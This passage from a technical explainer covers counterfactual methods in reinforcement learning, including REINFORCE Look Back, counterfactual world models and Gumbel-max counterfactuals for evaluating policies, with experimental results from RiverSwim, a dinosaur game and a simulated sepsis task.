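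RLOO, an existing method, runs several trajectories from the same state and uses the average return of the others as the baseline for each. Kim and colleagues propose REINFORCE Look Back (RLB), which keeps one real trajectory and replaces the others with counterfactual versions of it. In these, the agent chooses its actions again, but chance has the same effect at each step as it did in the real trajectory.

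### Why any consistent structural model will do

RLB doesn't need the true structural causal model, which data cannot identify, because a policy gradient is an average over many occasions. Suppose a success scores 1 and a failure scores 0, and we take the difference between a real attempt at a and an imagined attempt at b. If the coin affects both actions in the same way, the difference is always 0. If it affects them in opposite ways, the difference is 1 on half the occasions and −1 on the other half. The average is 0 in both cases, which is correct because the two actions are equally good.

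The choice of structural model affects how much the estimates vary. With independent tosses for a and b, the difference is 0 half the time and 1 or −1 otherwise. Using the same toss for both removes all the variation if the coin affects the actions in the same way, but doubles the variance if it affects them in opposite ways, because the difference is then always 1 or −1.

Kim and colleagues prove that RLB's estimate is correct on average when it uses exact counterfactuals from any structural model that matches the transition probabilities, provided that the noise is independent between steps. They tested this in RiverSwim, a small environment where an agent must swim against a current to reach a large reward. All the structural models they tried gave average gradients in almost exactly the right direction. Using the same noise for the actual and counterfactual outcomes gave no consistent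 benefit while the policy was random, but roughly halved the variance when the policy was close to optimal.

Sharing luck can also make learning worse. In a test where chance determined which of two actions was better, RLB had 3.45 times the variance of RLOO. Adding luck that affected both actions equally lowered this ratio, eventually to 0.35.

### When counterfactuals are easier to learn

A counterfactual model can be easier to learn than an ordinary one because it doesn't have to predict randomness that can be inferred from what happened. In one of the experiments, the agent receives a target number, c, and chooses a number, a. The environment adds a random error, u, and the reward is higher when a + u is closer to c. An ordinary model has to learn how u varies. A counterfactual model receives the actual result, a + u, and only has to learn to add a′ − a to it to predict the result of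 choosing a′ instead.

Kim and colleagues prove that, with N pairs of transitions that share the same luck, the expected error of a counterfactual model is at most

(1 + ln M)/N

where M is the number of candidate models, one of which must be correct. The error is a squared distance between the predicted and true probability distributions. This limit doesn't depend on how complicated the luck is. An ordinary model trained on 2N separate transitions has to learn the distribution of the luck as well, so its worst-case error is at least the error of learning that distribution. The counterfactual model is therefore guaranteed an advantage over the ordinary model's worst case if luck can take enough different values, or if it changes the next state much more than the action does.

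A counterfactual model's advantage comes from chance outcomes that can be inferred from the observed transition, such as which obstacle appeared. Other outcomes remain unknown, such as the result of a gamble the agent didn't take, and the model still has to represent uncertainty about them.

The table shows how much this can matter in the number-guessing task. It gives the variance of the policy-gradient estimate for a policy that chooses at random, with u drawn from a normal distribution.

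| Standard deviation of u | RLOO, real trajectories | RLOO, ordinary model | RLB, exact counterfactuals | RLB, learned counterfactual model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 70.6 | 70.5 | 70.6 | 70.6 |
| 30 | 18,794 | 18,539 | 1,551 | 1,551 |
| 60 | 268,276 | 265,281 | 5,989 | 5,987 |

When there was almost no luck, sharing it gained nothing. At the highest level of luck, RLB reduced the variance by a factor of about 45. The ordinary model also introduced a systematic error 1.79 times as large as the gradient, compared with 0.003 times for the counterfactual model. With a standard deviation of 30, the average reward after 10 million interactions (where the best possible was 0) was −15.0 for RLB with exact counterfactuals and −38.9 for RLOO with real trajectories.

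In a second experiment, up to 60 agents each had their own target but all received the same reward. Each agent's reward therefore depended partly on luck, in the form of the other agents' choices. An ordinary model has to predict all of those choices, but a counterfactual model can infer their combined effect from the result. The counterfactual models were again easier to learn, and agents that used them outperformed the alternatives with the same amount of real interaction.

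### Counterfactuals from ordinary recordings

To train these models, the researchers ran a simulator twice with the same random events, which nobody can do in the real world. They therefore tested another approach on a modified version of Chrome's dinosaur game, in which the player must jump over, duck under or ignore obstacles.

The experiment started with an ordinary diffusion model, which turns random noise into the next frame, trained on 150,000 recorded decisions. Running the model backwards found noise that would produce the real next frame. Running it forwards from that noise with a different action gave the counterfactual. The ordinary model often generated different obstacles at the edge of the screen. The counterfactual version mostly kept the real ones, reducing the pixel error in that region from 9.57 to 2.34.

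The table shows the average results over 15 training runs. Survival is the number of decisions before the first collision.

| Method | Share of obstacles hit | Survival |
|---|---|---|
| RLOO, simulator | 7.3% | 103.6 |
| RLOO, ordinary model | 7.9% | 97.5 |
| RLB, simulator | 3.3% | 113.9 |
| RLB, counterfactual model | 3.8% | 109.0 |

The difference in collisions is less certain than it looks. The standard deviation across RLOO's runs was about 14 percentage points, which a single very bad run out of 15 could produce. PPO, a standard model-free method, hit 3.3% of the obstacles without using counterfactuals. With the counterfactual model, 100 policy updates took 75 minutes, compared with about 7 minutes for RLB with the simulator.

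Running the model backwards also failed to recover noise that was independent of the agent's action. A classifier identified the agent's actual action from the recovered noise 98% of the time, compared with 33% by guessing. This could bias the baseline, but another classifier detected no extra trace of the actual action in the finished counterfactual frames, and the measured bias was small.

The method also worked on tasks where a reward comes long after the action that earned it. In one, an agent must pick up a key, pass a series of random rewards, and then open a door to reach a treasure. RLB with a learned counterfactual model succeeded 98.2% of the time, about the same as PPO. In another, the agent makes choices in several contexts and sees the result of each only when it returns to that context. RLB succeeded almost every time, while RLOO succeeded 93.6% of the time with an ordinary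 world model and 82.0% with real trajectories.

### Judging a particular decision

The choice of structural model matters much more when someone has to judge a single decision. Oberst and Sontag give the example of medical malpractice, where proving fault requires showing that the injury would not have happened "but for" the lapse in care. If treatment a failed and the patient died, the doctor may be blameless in one structural model and responsible in another that fits the same medical records, and averaging the two verdicts over many patients doesn't settle this patient's case.

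One response is to rule out structural models that seem unreasonable. Oberst and Sontag give an example in which the agent reaches state 2 and the model implies that another action would have led to state 3, even though that action makes state 3 less likely and leaves the probability of state 2 unchanged. They exclude such models by assuming counterfactual stability, which means that the result can change to another state only if the new action multiplies that state's probability by a larger factor than the observed state's.

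Their Gumbel-max model satisfies this assumption. For each possible next state j, it draws a random number g_j from a Gumbel distribution, and the next state is the one with the largest value of

log P(j|s,a) + g_j

To answer a hindsight question, the model infers what the random numbers could have been, keeps them, and replaces the probabilities with those for the other action. This works with any transition model with discrete states, but no data can show that the world works this way. In the coin example, stability implies that b would have failed whenever a did, which is true of the farmer's beans and peas but not of the gambler's heads and tails.

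Such counterfactuals can still help people find mistakes in a policy. Oberst and Sontag simulated 1,000 patients with sepsis and trained a treatment policy on records that left out blood glucose and diabetes. Standard evaluation methods wrongly rated the new policy above the one that had produced the records. Oberst and Sontag then looked at the 10% of cases in which the patient had died but the model predicted survival under the new policy. In one of these, the new policy would have stopped treatment while the patient's glucose was dangerously low. A doctor with the full chart could spot this error without trusting the counterfactual.

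A more cautious approach is to calculate a range of answers, as with the formula for a and b. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2026) does this for whole sequences of actions and also allows for errors in transition probabilities estimated from limited data. Given a failure, the method finds the smallest number of actions that would have had to change for the expected return to reach a chosen level, even in the worst case within the ranges.

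In one grid-world example, an agent walked into a fire. With one action changed, most counterfactual paths avoided the fire, but none reached the goal. With two changed, over 60% reached it. The number of actions at fault therefore depends on whether the agent is judged on avoiding the fire or on reaching the goal.

Lally and colleagues found that the Gumbel-max model often underestimated how many actions would have had to change. They also compared the worst-case returns of the policies each method recommended on Frozen Lake, where an agent crosses slippery ice. Their own method scored 34.6, almost the same as with exact transition probabilities, while the Gumbel-max method scored −4.8. However, their ranges also assume counterfactual stability and that observing a result cannot make it less likely in the counterfactual. The method would still give the gambler the wrong answer under these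 assumptions, but the ranges are often as wide as 0 to 1 without them.

### Choosing the next action

A planner can choose its next action without determining which structural model is correct. It has not yet observed the next coin flip, so a and b each have a 1/2 chance of success in either model. Each plan therefore has the same value in both models, and the transition model is enough to find the best plan.

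A failure does matter to the next choice if the hidden circumstances last, as they did for the colour-blind agent at the two-button door. But that agent could try both buttons on the same door, so an ordinary model with memory of past attempts was enough.

Hindsight can even be a misleading guide to the next choice. Suppose the driver from the first example takes the bridge, meets a jam and turns back, getting home after 30 minutes. The ring road always takes 20 minutes, so it would have been faster that evening. But the bridge takes 18 minutes on average, so it was still the better choice, and the driver should take it again tomorrow if the chance of a jam hasn't changed.
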